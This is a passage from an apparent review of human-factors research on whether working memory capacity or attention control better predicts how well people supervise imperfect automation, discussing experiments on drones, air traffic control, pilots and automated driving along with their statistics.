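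In the tank task, people followed the aid less as the session went on, especially if it was unreliable, although tired people might be expected to leave more to it. People with the 60% reliable aid gave an average workload rating of about 40, compared with 32 for the others, although both groups had the same drones and tasks. Unreliable automation adds to workload because people have to check and correct it. Researchers can vary task load and reliability independently, but the workload an operator experiences depends on both.

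### Errors that come at busy times

In real work, task load and reliability may not vary independently. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes an experiment in which people received automated advice about steering a ship past another. The closer the ships would come if nobody acted, the harder it was to judge the safest manoeuvre. The researchers made the automation err more often on the harder cases because they considered this highly plausible in the real world.

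Under this pattern, a good supervisor would add most of their value in a small part of the job. Suppose Mira and Joel's aid is 95% reliable on quiet shifts and 65% reliable on busy ones. If both kinds of shift have the same number of cases, the aid's average reliability is 80%, but seven out of every eight errors occur on busy shifts. Given the earlier figures for Joel's accuracy under each load, Mira would be ahead by 1 point on quiet shifts and by 10.5 on busy ones. An experiment that used an 80% reliable aid at every load would understate how much the two supervisors differ on busy shifts, where most of the errors occur.

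In the return-to-manual experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, automation reliability stayed constant, and students' odds of catching a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75 with each extra point of perceived workload. A student who normally resolves 70% of missed conflicts has odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33. Dividing those odds by 1.75 gives 1.33, which is a 57% chance. Dividing the percentage itself would wrongly give 40%.

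The factor was 2.02 for students whose automation only highlighted possible conflicts and 1.51 for those whose automation resolved them. The researchers found no evidence that the effects of workload differed between the two groups, so the gap is not good evidence that workload does more harm when people have more of the work to do. Fatigue also predicted failures to step in. An earlier study by the same team, with 102 participants and the more automated system, found no effect of workload. Griffiths and colleagues point out that people in the newer study reported higher workload, which may have made its effect easier to detect.

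When the two groups were combined, differences in average workload between students did not predict how many missed conflicts they resolved. Changes in each student's own workload mattered more. Researchers usually measure working memory capacity once and treat it as fixed, so they may overlook changes that lead the same operator to catch an error at one time and miss a similar one later.

A single reliability figure can also hide which part of the automation failed. In a related air traffic experiment, 192 participants used highlighting, automatic conflict resolution, or both, and the automation failed only once. When only the automatic resolution failed, the highlighting still directed people who had both to the right aircraft, and they noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had automatic resolution alone. But when both failed, they were 15 percentage points more likely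 to miss the conflict than people who had never had highlighting. They had apparently come to depend on the highlighting to direct their attention. A backup therefore helps most if it is unlikely to fail at the same time as the system it backs up.

### Too few failures to measure people well

Rare failures make automation safer but give researchers less data on how people handle them. Over 200 trials, an aid that is 80% reliable produces 40 failures, while one that is 95% reliable produces only 10. On average, Mira would correctly handle 28 of the 40 failures and 7 of the 10, while Joel would handle 20 and 5.

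Luck influences scores much more when there are fewer failures. Joel has only about a 4% chance of doing at least as well as Mira with 40 failures, but a 24% chance with 10, even though the difference in their abilities is the same. A researcher who ranked people by their scores on 10 failures would often get the order wrong.

The same problem weakens correlations with working memory capacity. Suppose people handle 60% of failures correctly on average, with a true standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and this ability has a true correlation of 0.30 with capacity. The table shows the expected observed correlation when the capacity test has a reliability of 0.78, and roughly how many participants a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting it.

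| Failures per person | Expected correlation | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.24 | 140 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 220 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 290 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 1,200 |

Griffiths and colleagues gave each student six automation failures, and the highlighting experiment gave each participant one. Those designs are reasonable for comparing groups, since every participant contributes to the average, but poor for finding out which individuals are better at catching errors.

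Response times don't solve the problem. In the data from Griffiths and colleagues, only about 15% of the variation in how quickly people resolved conflicts the automation missed came from stable differences between people. If a student resolved all six conflicts, their average time would have a reliability of only about 0.5. The reliability would be lower for students who overlooked some conflicts, because they would have fewer times to average.

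More testing would help, but it is slow. At six failures every 90 minutes, testing one person on 40 failures would take ten hours. With a system that is 99.9% reliable, it would take 40,000 cases. Researchers can make failures more frequent instead, but people who see the automation fail every few minutes may learn to watch it more closely than they would at work. An experiment with an 80% reliable aid can therefore measure individual differences fairly precisely, but in people who are unusually alert to errors.

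Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, recommend collecting several measures of an operator's state in real time and using them to tailor help to each operator. Researchers can collect these measures without waiting for the automation to fail, but they would still need failures to show that the measures predict who will catch the next one.

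## Is working memory or attention control the better predictor?

Working memory capacity predicted performance with automation in some of the experiments above but not others. Randall Engle, who helped create OSPAN, now argues that span tests predict so many things mainly because they require attention control. This is the general ability to keep attention on a goal and resist distraction, whether or not there is much to remember. If he is right, a direct test of attention control should be better than OSPAN at predicting how well people supervise automation.

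### What a span score mixes together

Someone taking OSPAN has to store letters, switch to arithmetic, return to the letters, and keep letters from earlier sets out of the answer. Two people with equally good storage could therefore get different scores if one is easier to distract. In terms of Baddeley and Hitch's model, Draheim and colleagues consider the central executive more important than the stores.

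Some of the best evidence for attention control comes from tasks with almost nothing to remember. People with low span scores are worse at looking away from a flashing distractor. When they listen to one voice and ignore another, they more often notice their own name in the voice they are meant to ignore. Lee and Engle (2026), in *Beyond Working Memory Capacity*, add that when people have to monitor both voices, high scorers are more likely to hear their name. High scorers seem to direct their attention wherever the task requires, and extra storage wouldn't obviously help with that.

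Engle's group distinguishes maintenance, which is keeping relevant information active, from disengagement, which is dropping information that no longer matters. They think span tests depend more on maintenance and reasoning tests more on disengagement. This might explain some of the weak results in experiments with wrong advice. An operator who remembers every fuel level may still struggle to abandon a plausible Plan A, and an OSPAN score would predict that poorly. Those experiments did not test this explanation.

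The statistical case for the theory dates from 1999, when Engle and colleagues gave people complex span tasks, simple span tasks and tests of fluid intelligence. After they removed what the complex tasks shared with the simple ones, the remainder still predicted fluid intelligence, with a standardized coefficient of 0.49, while short-term memory did not. Engle's team interpreted the remainder as attention but had not measured attention directly. Burgoyne, Tsukahara and colleagues (2023), in *Nature and measurement of attention control*, concede that most studies supporting the theory have used working memory tasks as a stand-in for attention.

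### Measuring attention in 90 seconds

Direct tests of attention control already existed, but many were unreliable. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a word's letters, which is hard when the word "red" appears in blue. Researchers usually subtract a person's response time on matching trials from their time on conflicting trials. If both times have a reliability of 0.90 and correlate at 0.80, the earlier formula for difference scores gives a reliability of only 0.50. This means that 50% of the variation in scores reflects the ability, which is too low for ranking individuals. Burgoyne and colleagues give the figure as 25%, but reliability is already a share of variance.

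Burgoyne and colleagues designed three replacements, called Stroop Squared, Flanker Squared and Simon Squared, in which both the item and the possible answers can be misleading. In Stroop Squared, a person sees a coloured word and clicks whichever of two other words names its colour. The four kinds of trial are equally common.

| Target | Left option | Right option | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
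| RED in red | RED in red | BLUE in blue | Left |
| RED in blue | RED in red | BLUE in blue | Right |
| RED in red | RED in blue | BLUE in red | Left |
| RED in blue | RED in blue | BLUE in red | Right |

The last row shows the hardest kind of item. The target is the word RED in blue letters. The person has to ignore the word's meaning, notice that the letters are blue and look for the word BLUE. The correct option, on the right, is a different word in a different colour, while the wrong option is an exact copy of the target. When everything matches, as in the first row, even someone who has forgotten the rule will probably click the correct option.

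After 30 seconds of practice, people have 90 seconds to answer as many items as they can. They gain a point for each correct answer and lose one for each error, so random clicking would produce a score of about zero. Flanker Squared applies the same idea to rows of arrows. In Simon Squared, people match an arrow to the word LEFT or RIGHT, and the arrow and words can appear on the misleading side of the screen. In all three tasks, people only have to remember the rule.

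On average, the three tests had higher internal consistency than the automated OSPAN (0.95 versus 0.78) but lower test-retest reliability (0.67 versus 0.83). The retest comparison is rough because the samples and the gaps between sessions differed. Still, a test can give very consistent scores on one day without being a good measure of a lasting ability.

The new scoring method also gives an advantage to people who are simply fast. The old method subtracted one response time from another to remove this advantage, and it removed much of it. The new one counts correct answers in 90 seconds, so a high Squared score could reflect quick reading and clicking as well as attention control. Any comparison with OSPAN therefore needs a separate measure of processing speed.

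Self-report scales avoid the speed problem but introduce others. Jessie Chen, Michael Barnes and Julia Wright, who studied people supervising robots for the US Army, measured attention control with a questionnaire in which people rate, for example, how well they concentrate when there is noise around them. Such ratings cover months of ordinary life instead of a minute and a half in a laboratory, but they also depend on how well people know themselves and whom they compare themselves with. Someone in a noisy office may feel easily distracted while coping better than most people would. Questionnaires and performance tests of attention often correlate only weakly, so a result from one kind of measure shouldn't count as support for a result from the other.

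### A comparison on busy multitasking

In *Knowledge, attention, and psychomotor ability* (2024), Mashburn, Burgoyne and colleagues tested 321 people aged 18 to 35 in a laboratory at Georgia Tech. Participants took the three Squared tests, two spatial span tests and three tests of processing speed, in which they compared digits, letters or patterns as quickly as they could. They also answered practice questions like those on the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), which covers mathematics and vocabulary, and took the US Navy's Performance Based Measures, a set of aviation tests taken mostly with a joystick and throttle.

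The researchers wanted to know which of these tests predicted performance in three simulated jobs that required multitasking. In one, participants searched their memory for letters, added numbers, and monitored a display and a series of sounds, all at once.

The table shows how strongly each ability correlated with multitasking. The first column of numbers gives the average correlation for single tests. The second gives the correlation between latent variables, which are statistical estimates of what several tests of the same ability have in common.

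| Ability | Average for single tests | Latent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention control | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Processing speed | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| Knowledge (AFQT) | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Navy aviation tests | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Working memory capacity | 0.25 | 0.52 |

In Mashburn and colleagues' study, attention control clearly predicted multitasking better than working memory capacity did. With processing speed controlled, attention control had a standardized coefficient of 0.52, compared with a nonsignificant 0.06 for working memory capacity. Measurement error in the two span tests doesn't explain the gap, because their reliabilities were about 0.75, and correcting for this would raise their average correlation with multitasking only from 0.25 to 0.29.

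Attention control was a weaker predictor than some of the other abilities, although Mashburn and colleagues had expected it to be the dominant one, ahead of the AFQT and the Navy tests. In their next model, they replaced working memory capacity with the AFQT and the Navy tests. Processing speed now had a coefficient of 0.45, the AFQT 0.36 and attention control 0.31, which was only just significant (p = 0.045). The Navy tests did not improve the prediction. The study is therefore good evidence for preferring these attention tests to span tests, but only weakly supports the claim that attention control is the main ability behind multitasking.

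In an earlier online study with 474 people, attention control had looked like a much stronger predictor. It explained 55% of the variation in multitasking by itself, and neither the AFQT nor the Wonderlic, another knowledge test, improved the prediction. But that study didn't measure processing speed or working memory capacity, and participants could have looked up answers to the knowledge tests at home. Mashburn and colleagues suspect that this is why the AFQT improved the prediction only in the laboratory.

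Some of the advantage of the Squared tests may come from their format. In both the Squared tests and the simulated jobs, people use a mouse to earn points under time pressure, whereas span tests reward accurate recall. Controlling for speed probably removes some of this overlap, since people used a mouse in the speed tests too. The multitasks may also have required little memory. In the online version, participants could redisplay the letters they were supposed to remember, but lost points for doing so. Both span tests were spatial, so the study doesn't show how OSPAN would have compared.

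### What a mediation test leaves open

Engle's group often supports its theory with mediation tests. These divide the link between two variables into a part that runs through a third variable and a part that doesn't. For working memory capacity and performance, the calculation is

total link = direct path + (path from capacity to attention × path from attention to performance),

where the path from attention to performance holds capacity constant.

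The laboratory correlations from Mashburn and colleagues can serve as an example, leaving processing speed aside. Working memory capacity correlated at 0.52 with multitasking and, by coincidence, also at 0.52 with attention control. Attention control correlated at 0.91 with multitasking. These figures give

0.52 = 0.06 + (0.52 × 0.88).

Attention control accounts for nearly 90% of the link between working memory capacity and multitasking. Researchers call this "full mediation" when the remaining direct path is too small to be statistically significant.

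The word "mediation" suggests that capacity improves attention, which then improves performance. In Engle's theory, attention control improves both span scores and performance. If there is no direct path between capacity and performance, both accounts predict the same correlation between the two (0.52 × 0.91 = 0.47), so a mediation test on these data can't distinguish them. It also can't rule out that something else, such as motivation or experience with computer games, raises scores on both the attention tests and the multitasks.

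Mashburn and colleagues found that attention control fully accounted for the link between the Navy tests and multitasking, but the Navy tests did not account for the link between attention control and multitasking. This comparison helps in choosing a test because it shows which scores contain information that the others lack. It doesn't show that attention control causes good performance on the Navy tests or multitasking.

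The non-significant direct path from working memory capacity also doesn't rule out a modest separate contribution. Its coefficient is 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval of very roughly −0.06 to 0.18.

How much of the link between working memory capacity and fluid intelligence attention control explains also depends on the tests used. Draheim and colleagues describe an earlier study of 396 people in which attention control fully accounted for the link when it was measured with several combinations of tests scored by accuracy, but not with tests scored by reaction time. When Burgoyne and colleagues accounted for attention control using the Squared tests, the correlation between working memory capacity and fluid intelligence fell substantially, from 0.63 to 0.40, but much of it remained unexplained by measured attention control.

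An experiment that changed the task could give better evidence about causes. Researchers could make drone readings disappear after two seconds in one condition to increase memory demand, and flash irrelevant messages in another to add distraction. If low OSPAN scorers performed worse mainly because of the flashing messages, Engle's explanation would be much more plausible.

### Attention control with imperfect automation

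Pak, McLaughlin and Engle (2023), in *The Relevance of Attention Control, Not Working Memory, in Human Factors*, urge researchers in the field to measure attention control instead of working memory. One of their reasons is that a designer can't tell from a correlation with OSPAN scores alone which problem to solve. Suppose operators with low scores overlook a conflict between two drones. They might have forgotten an altitude, or a radio call might have distracted them. Keeping every altitude on the screen would help people who forget, but the extra clutter could make things worse for people who are easily distracted.

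Pak, McLaughlin and Engle also argue that the Squared tests are practical, because they take about ten minutes in total and people find them easier to understand than existing measures. The tests may also be less tied to a particular culture, though Stroop Squared and Simon Squared still require reading. None of this shows that attention control predicts how people handle automation errors. Mashburn and colleagues' simulated jobs can't show it either, because they had no automated aid that could give bad advice.

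*The Role of Attention Control in Automation Performance* (Textor, 2023), a doctoral dissertation by the same author as the taxi experiment, makes the most direct comparison. Its first study examined how attention control relates to the accuracy of people's decisions with automation. People with higher ability were more accurate when they used information automation, but not when they used decision automation, because the higher degree of automation disproportionately helped people with lower attention control. This makes sense if finding the answer in a table of information demands more attention than accepting or rejecting a recommendation. The dissertation's abstract calls the ability working memory in one sentence and attention control in the next, although the point of the project is to separate the two.

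The second study compared the two abilities using hierarchical regression, which tests how much each new predictor adds to those already entered. In most conditions, attention control significantly improved the prediction of decision accuracy beyond working memory. This added predictive value is called incremental validity.

Showing that one predictor has incremental validity over the other doesn't show that it is the better predictor. Suppose attention control and working memory each correlate at 0.35 with accuracy and at 0.30 with each other. Working memory alone explains 12% of the variation in accuracy, and adding attention control raises this to 19%, a gain of 7 percentage points. If attention control is entered first, adding working memory produces the same 7-point gain. To show that attention control is better, a study has to report both orders or compare the two coefficients directly.

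The regression results would also be more informative if they held when wrong advice was analyzed separately. Overall accuracy can hide how people handle errors, as it did in the earlier master's theses.

Attention control may also affect how much automation people want. In *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019), people with higher attention control preferred lower levels of automation. Participants in general performed better when the researchers assigned them a fixed level than when they could choose, so a preference isn't a reliable sign of what a person needs. *Paying Attention to Trust*, an exploratory study, found that attention control correlated with the general tendency to trust automation and with negative attitudes towards robots. Ku also found that people with better attention control trusted automation more before it failed. Such people might trust automation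 more yet want less of it, perhaps because they need less help. Attention control could predict performance partly because it affects how much people rely on an aid, as well as how well they check it.

For busy multitasking, then, attention control is the better-supported predictor. For automation errors, the evidence leans the same way but is much thinner and comes from a small circle of researchers. Engle and Richard Pak co-wrote both the multitasking study and the argument for switching to attention control. Pak also chaired Textor's dissertation committee, and Cyrus Foroughi, another co-author of the multitasking study, sat on it. Engle's laboratory distributes both span and attention tests, so the researchers aren't simply promoting their own product, but a comparison by people with no stake in the theory would be worth more than another from the same group.

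### Is attention control a single ability?

Alodie Rey-Mermet, Klaus Oberauer and colleagues doubt that attention control is a single ability. If it were, people who resist distraction well on one test would tend to do so on others. But scores on these tests often correlate so weakly that researchers struggle to find a common factor. Burgoyne and colleagues respond that low reliability can hide real relationships, which is a fair objection when the tests are based on differences in response time.

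Unreliable measurement is a less convincing explanation for the results of a 2019 study by Rey-Mermet's team. They scored their attention control tests by accuracy, and the scores were reliable. They still found no coherent factor, and the individual tests were unrelated to working memory capacity or fluid intelligence.

The Squared tests correlated with one another at about 0.5 in Mashburn and colleagues' laboratory study, but some of that agreement could come from their shared time limit, scoring rule and way of responding. Better evidence is that the factor common to the three tests correlated at 0.81 with a factor based on established attention tests, which look quite different. In one of those, a symbol flashes on one side of the screen and people have to look the other way to identify a letter.

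But some of the established tests also require memory. In selective visual arrays, people briefly see red and blue rectangles, pay attention to one colour and judge whether a rectangle of that colour has changed its angle. Burgoyne and colleagues use this as an attention test, but acknowledge that performance seems to depend on both attention control and working memory capacity. If an "attention" score partly measures memory, it will account for some of what memory tests predict.

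Engle's group has also described attention in different ways. Mashburn, Tsukahara and Engle write that attention is unitary and that people can switch it between tasks but not divide it. Lee and Engle write that attention control is not unitary, and they separate it into maintaining goals, resolving interference and disengaging. These positions may be compatible, since one general ability can have several related parts. But the parts could matter differently for supervising automation, because ignoring an irrelevant radio call and abandoning a bad plan may not depend on quite the same skill.

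In *The Meaning of Attention Control* (2024), Oberauer objects that attention control is a vague concept. Researchers sometimes use it to mean control over attention and sometimes to mean attention's control over a person's other thoughts and actions. Oberauer proposes defining it as the ability to prioritize the mental representations relevant to the person's current goal. By this definition, choosing the wrong goal is not a failure of attention control.

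Attention tests should predict automation bias better when it comes from distraction than when it comes from a decision not to check. Suppose an operator decides that the aid is good enough and watches the map instead of checking Plan A. If Plan A is wrong, the operator has made a bad decision about what to check, but their attention was where they intended it to be. An operator who meant to check Plan A but was distracted by a chat message failed at attention control.

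### What storage might still explain

Even some results that favour attention control leave a role for storage. Mashburn and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which Thomas Redick and colleagues found that attention control and short-term storage together, rather than attention control alone, accounted for the link between working memory capacity and multitasking. Redick's team used attention tests that overlapped less with one another than the Squared tests do. With better tests, attention control might have accounted for more of the link and storage for less. Mashburn and colleagues had better attention tests but did not include separate tests of short-term storage, so they could not measure how much storage adds.

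Lee and Engle discuss several studies in which storage predicted reasoning and attention added little to the prediction. They object that some of this work tested only how well people select relevant information, not how well they maintain goals or resist interference. The objection is reasonable, since narrow attention tests will tend to favour storage, but a study that measures attention broadly and storage with two spatial tests will tend to favour attention.

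In other theories, working memory capacity depends on how well people bind items to their context, such as a battery reading to the right drone, or how well they search long-term memory. Lee and Engle regard these theories as complementary, because researchers often think that binding and searching depend on goal-directed control. This makes the attention theory hard to test, because no result could favour a rival if every rival mechanism counts as a form of attention control. The theory would be stronger if it included a task in which memory should matter but attention should not. Draheim and colleagues come close to this by suggesting that short-term and working memory capacity might matter more than attention control for how quickly people encode information into long-term memory.

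Supervising drones may include some tasks that depend on memory. An operator who returns from an interruption has to recall which drone was low on fuel, and resisting distraction won't help if the operator never stored the reading. A fair comparison of working memory and attention control would include moments like this as well as busy periods with many distractions.

### Spatial ability, fluid intelligence and multitasking ability

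Chen, Barnes and Wright's research points to spatial ability as another possible predictor. Their participants supervised teams or convoys of robots with help from a route-planning assistant called RoboLeader, while also looking for threats. People with higher spatial ability tended to do better at tasks that required scanning maps and video. This could help explain why McKendrick and colleagues found that spatial working memory predicted team performance better than their other memory measures did.

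Mashburn and colleagues included a spatial test of this kind, in which participants used a map and the view from an uncrewed aircraft to work out which way the aircraft was facing. Scores correlated with multitasking at 0.36 on average, higher than the average for the span tests, although only 139 people had usable scores. Attention control fully accounted for this link. But the simulated jobs involved little navigation. In jobs that use a moving map and a camera feed, spatial ability might well predict some differences in performance that attention tests don't.

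Fluid intelligence, or reasoning ability, is harder to rule out as an explanation. Burgoyne and colleagues describe an earlier study in which attention control and fluid intelligence predicted multitasking about equally well, and each improved on the other's prediction. In their own data, the two together with processing speed fully accounted for differences in multitasking ability. Mashburn and colleagues didn't include fluid intelligence in their models, so some of what they credit to attention control may be due to reasoning. Reasoning could matter even more when automation gives bad advice, because an operator has to work out why a plausible plan is wrong. In Ku's experiment, reasoning also predicted how much trust people regained, but working memory did not.

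Another approach is to measure multitasking ability. *How Multi-Tasking Ability Impacts Performance, Workload, Situation Awareness, Stress and Trust* (2026) investigated whether this ability changes the benefits and costs of supervising imperfect automation in simulated air traffic control. A multitasking test has an advantage as a predictor because it resembles the job, but for the same reason it explains performance poorly. In Mashburn and colleagues' study, multitasking correlated at about 0.9 with both attention control and processing speed, so a person could do well through either. To find out which ability helps when the automation fails, researchers would also have to give the same people attention, speed and span tests.

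## How strong is the relationship, and does it hold outside the laboratory?

The results of small experiments on working memory and automation conflict so often that no single experiment can show how strong the relationship is. Brady and colleagues combined such studies in a meta-analysis for the US Air Force and found an average correlation of 0.43 between working memory and performance with automation.

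### The Air Force meta-analysis

Brady and colleagues included studies that measured at least one personal characteristic and one outcome of interest. For performance with automation, participants also had to interact with an automated system or receive its help during the task, so the researchers excluded results from people who steered a drone entirely by remote control.

They searched three databases, followed up references and asked researchers for correlations missing from their papers. Their listed search terms include "automation", "individual differences", "personality" and "vigilance", but not "working memory", so they could have missed relevant studies.

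When a study reported several correlations from the same people, the researchers combined them into one. They then averaged across studies, giving larger samples more weight:

average correlation = sum of (participants × correlation) / total participants.

If a study of 20 people finds a correlation of 0.60 and a study of 100 finds 0.30, the average weighted by sample size is 0.35, and the simple average is 0.45. Brady and colleagues also used a random-effects model, which allows the true correlation to differ between settings, so their average may not match the correlation in any particular workplace.

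| Ability | Performance with automation | Monitoring | Multitasking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Attention control | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Fluid intelligence | No studies found | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Spatial ability had the highest correlation with performance using automation, at 0.52. The correlations for attention control were lower, but they are weak evidence against Engle's theory because they come from questionnaires instead of performance tests. Researchers in this area use tests of monitoring and switching as well as OSPAN, so the working memory correlations are not specific to OSPAN.

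Fluid intelligence is a more serious rival explanation. If it correlates at 0.6 with working memory, the multitasking figures imply a standardized coefficient of 0.40 for fluid intelligence and only 0.03 for working memory when both are in the same regression. The same calculation isn't possible for performance with automation, because Brady and colleagues found no studies of it that measured fluid intelligence.

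Working memory correlates more strongly with using automation than with monitoring or multitasking, which is odd because those two activities make up so much of the job. Using automation might demand more memory than either activity does alone, or the 0.43 could be too high. Brady and colleagues cite four simulator studies, all from Parasuraman's circle, as evidence that working memory predicts performance with automation. Two of these are the papers led by de Visser and Ahmed, so the meta-analysis may have counted the same people twice.

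The report also contains at least one puzzling result. People prone to boredom supposedly performed better with automation (r = 0.31), but the explanation offered is that boredom makes it hard to stay vigilant, which would make sense only if they performed worse.

### What a correlation of 0.43 means

Squaring the correlation of 0.43 gives 0.18, so working memory accounts for about 18% of the variation in performance. The other 82% reflects everything else, including other abilities, experience, sleep and measurement error.

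Suppose an employer picks two operators at random. If both variables follow a bell curve, the chance that the one with the better working memory also performs better is

½ + arcsin(r) / π,

which is 64% for a correlation of 0.43. That is clearly better than a coin toss, but the employer would still be wrong about more than a third of such pairs.

The correlation also describes performance in general, so it does not show that people with higher capacity catch more of the automation's errors.

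A correlation from a small sample is also very imprecise. To calculate a 95% confidence interval, researchers first convert the correlation to a quantity called Fisher's z:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3),

where n is the number of participants. For a study of 30 people that finds a correlation of 0.43, z is 0.46 and its standard error is 0.19. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives z-values of 0.08 and 0.84, which convert back to correlations of 0.08 and 0.68. Working memory might therefore explain less than 1% of the variation in performance or nearly half of it.

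| Participants | 95% interval around a correlation of 0.43 |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.08 to 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.26 to 0.58 |
| 300 | 0.33 to 0.52 |

Two studies of 30 people could thus find correlations of 0.15 and 0.60 without disagreeing about anything.

### Why the true figure could be lower or higher

Selective publication could have inflated the average correlation. With 30 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.20 and journals published only significant positive results, about 18% of studies would appear in print, with an average correlation of about 0.45. A meta-analysis of those papers would estimate the correlation at more than twice its true value, and adding more such papers would narrow the confidence interval without reducing the bias.

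Brady and colleagues asked researchers for unreported correlations, which reduces this problem for published papers but not for studies that were never published. They do not mention a test for selective publication in their description of the analysis.

Student samples cause a different problem. A student who takes part for course credit and isn't trying will do badly on both OSPAN and the drone simulation, and a few such students can create a correlation that has nothing to do with capacity. Licensed operators probably differ less in effort, at least during an assessment.

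Trained operators also differ less in ability, because employers have already rejected many of the weaker applicants. If an employer hired only the top half of applicants by working memory score, the standard deviation would fall by about 40%, and a correlation of 0.43 among applicants would fall to about 0.27 among those hired. Capacity would affect each person's work as much as before, but it would explain less of the difference between colleagues. Samples that combine students with people in their seventies have the opposite problem, because they contain a wider range of capacity than most workforces.

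Unreliable measurement makes the relationship look weaker than it is. If the capacity test had a reliability of 0.78 and the performance measure 0.70, an observed correlation of 0.43 would imply a true correlation of about 0.58. If the 0.43 is itself inflated, the corrected figure will be too high as well.

These biases may not cancel out, and the size of most of them is unknown. For a single test such as OSPAN, I would expect a correlation nearer 0.3 than 0.43 in a new group of novices. In Mashburn and colleagues' study of 321 people, the single span tests correlated at 0.25 with multitasking, and Textor's significant correlations between OSPAN and accuracy with automation were 0.30 to 0.34.

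### Interactions need much larger samples

It is much harder to establish whether capacity matters more under heavy load than whether it matters at all. Suppose half the participants in an experiment have a light load and half a heavy one. Researchers estimate the effect of capacity in each half and subtract one estimate from the other to get the interaction. Each estimate uses only half the people, and the errors in both affect the difference, so the interaction has twice the standard error of the average effect.

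When the standard error doubles, researchers need four times as many people to detect an effect of the same size. A study needs about 85 people for an 80% chance of detecting an average correlation of 0.30. If the correlation is 0.15 under a light load and 0.45 under a heavy one, the difference is also 0.30, but detecting it takes about 340 people. If the correlations are 0.225 and 0.375, the difference is only 0.15, and detecting it takes nearly 1,400.

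Testing everyone under both loads is usually more efficient than testing separate groups, because each person serves as their own comparison. But experiments on working memory and automation have often had a hundred participants or fewer, so the lack of a detected interaction is weak evidence that none exists.

A significant interaction from a small sample is also suspect. In the last example, the true difference is 0.15, but with 100 people split between the two loads, an estimated difference would have to reach about 0.38 to be significant. Any significant result in the right direction would therefore be at least two and a half times the true difference.

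### Trained pilots

The August 2026 meta-analysis by Huang and colleagues included only licensed pilots and cadets in flight training. Working memory, measured by tests including complex span, n-back and mental arithmetic, correlated at 0.40 with flight performance (95% interval about 0.32 to 0.48) across 19 results from 18 studies. This is good evidence that the relationship extends beyond students at unfamiliar consoles, although it concerns flying more than supervising automation.

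The interval covers only uncertainty about the average correlation, and the correlation varies more widely across individual settings. Based on the variation between results that Huang and colleagues report, the true correlation in a new setting would probably lie between about 0.16 and 0.60.

Huang and colleagues also looked for signs of selective publication. If journals reject small studies unless the results are striking, the small studies that are published should report larger correlations than the big ones. They found no such pattern, but they treat this as weak reassurance because they had only 31 studies and the results varied a lot. They were also cautious when a paper reported no figure for a correlation, entering zero if the paper called the result non-significant and 0.10 if it called it significant.

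*A systematic narrative review of the involvement of executive functions* (Enriquez-Geppert, Smit and colleagues, 2024) examined which parts of flying depend on working memory and other forms of mental control. It covered 12 studies with 856 pilots, whose flying experience ranged from none to 19,033 hours. The studies differed too much for their results to be averaged.

The relationship was clearest for radio communication. Among 97 pilots, a combined span score correlated at 0.76 with performance on a communication task. In another study, 91 pilots listened to air traffic control messages, repeated them, answered questions about the route and later drew it. Their scores on a sentence span test correlated with these measures at 0.40 to 0.46.

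These strong correlations are unsurprising because repeating a message with a new heading, altitude and speed is itself a memory test. OSPAN scores did not predict accuracy in Amaddio's call-sign task, which relied much less on memory.

In two studies, pilots preparing to land in a crosswind had to compare the wind with the aircraft's limit and decide whether to continue or abandon the approach. Ten of the 24 pilots in the first study, and half of the 32 in the second, wrongly continued. In both studies, pilots who made the right decision tended to score higher on the 2-back test. A formula combining 2-back scores, experience and impulsiveness correctly classified every pilot in the first study who wrongly continued and about 92% of the others. It would probably do worse with new pilots, because the researchers fitted it to the same 24 people.

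Enriquez-Geppert and colleagues describe the results for basic flying as mixed, but the studies disagree less than that suggests. The correlation between 2-back scores and deviation from the planned flight path was −0.35 in the first crosswind study and −0.41, after allowing for experience, in the second. (The negative sign means that pilots with better scores deviated less.) These results are nearly the same, although only the second was significant. A third study found no significant correlation using a spatial test, but with only 26 student pilots, a correlation much weaker than 0.39 would not have been significant.

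None of the 12 studies examined how pilots interact with automation. Ten measured performance in flight simulators, so their data on trained pilots do not come from actual flights.

Burgoyne (2025) reports results from military training, though for attention control rather than working memory. The trainees were student naval flight officers, who operate an aircraft's systems while someone else flies it. Attention control uniquely explained 11.8% of the variation in their preflight training results, but only 4.3% of the variation in their flight performance. The samples were small, so the drop could be chance, but a computer test could also plausibly predict classroom results better than work in the air.

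### Drivers taking back control

In automated driving, as in drone supervision, a person who has been doing little may suddenly have to act. *Highly automated driving* (2025) describes a simulator experiment with 118 drivers aged 20 to 60. The researchers analysed data from 113 of them.

The car drove itself at 110 km/h behind another vehicle while the participant read a text for about six minutes. Two seconds after the text stopped, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car, and an alarm signalled the participant to take over. The participant had eight seconds before reaching the stationary car. Two faster cars were approaching in the next lane, and the first entered the participant's blind spot three seconds after the alarm. To change lanes safely, the participant had to notice that car in the mirror and remember it once it was out of sight.

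Spatial working memory was the most important predictor of avoiding a collision, followed by skill at manually tracking a moving target and by annual mileage. The researchers measured spatial working memory with the Corsi task, in which people reproduce a sequence of locations. Memory should matter in this scenario because a crucial fact disappears from view. It might matter much less in a takeover where every hazard is visible.

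The best statistical model predicted the outcome correctly for 71% of drivers. In the earlier study that the scenario came from, 59% of drivers collided, so predicting a collision for everyone would have been right 59% of the time. The researchers compared several models and reported the most accurate one, which tends to overstate its accuracy with new drivers. They also excluded some people for swerving onto the emergency lane, losing control or not responding to the alarm. Those are some of the worst ways to fail a takeover, so excluding these people could have changed the apparent role of working memory.

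Drivers who were better at inhibition, the suppression of automatic responses, were more likely to collide. Perhaps they concentrated so hard on reading that they struggled to switch their attention to the road. Huang and colleagues found that inhibition was only weakly related to flight performance (0.16). Attention control involves more than inhibition, but these results are a reason not to assume that every test of attention control will predict good supervision.

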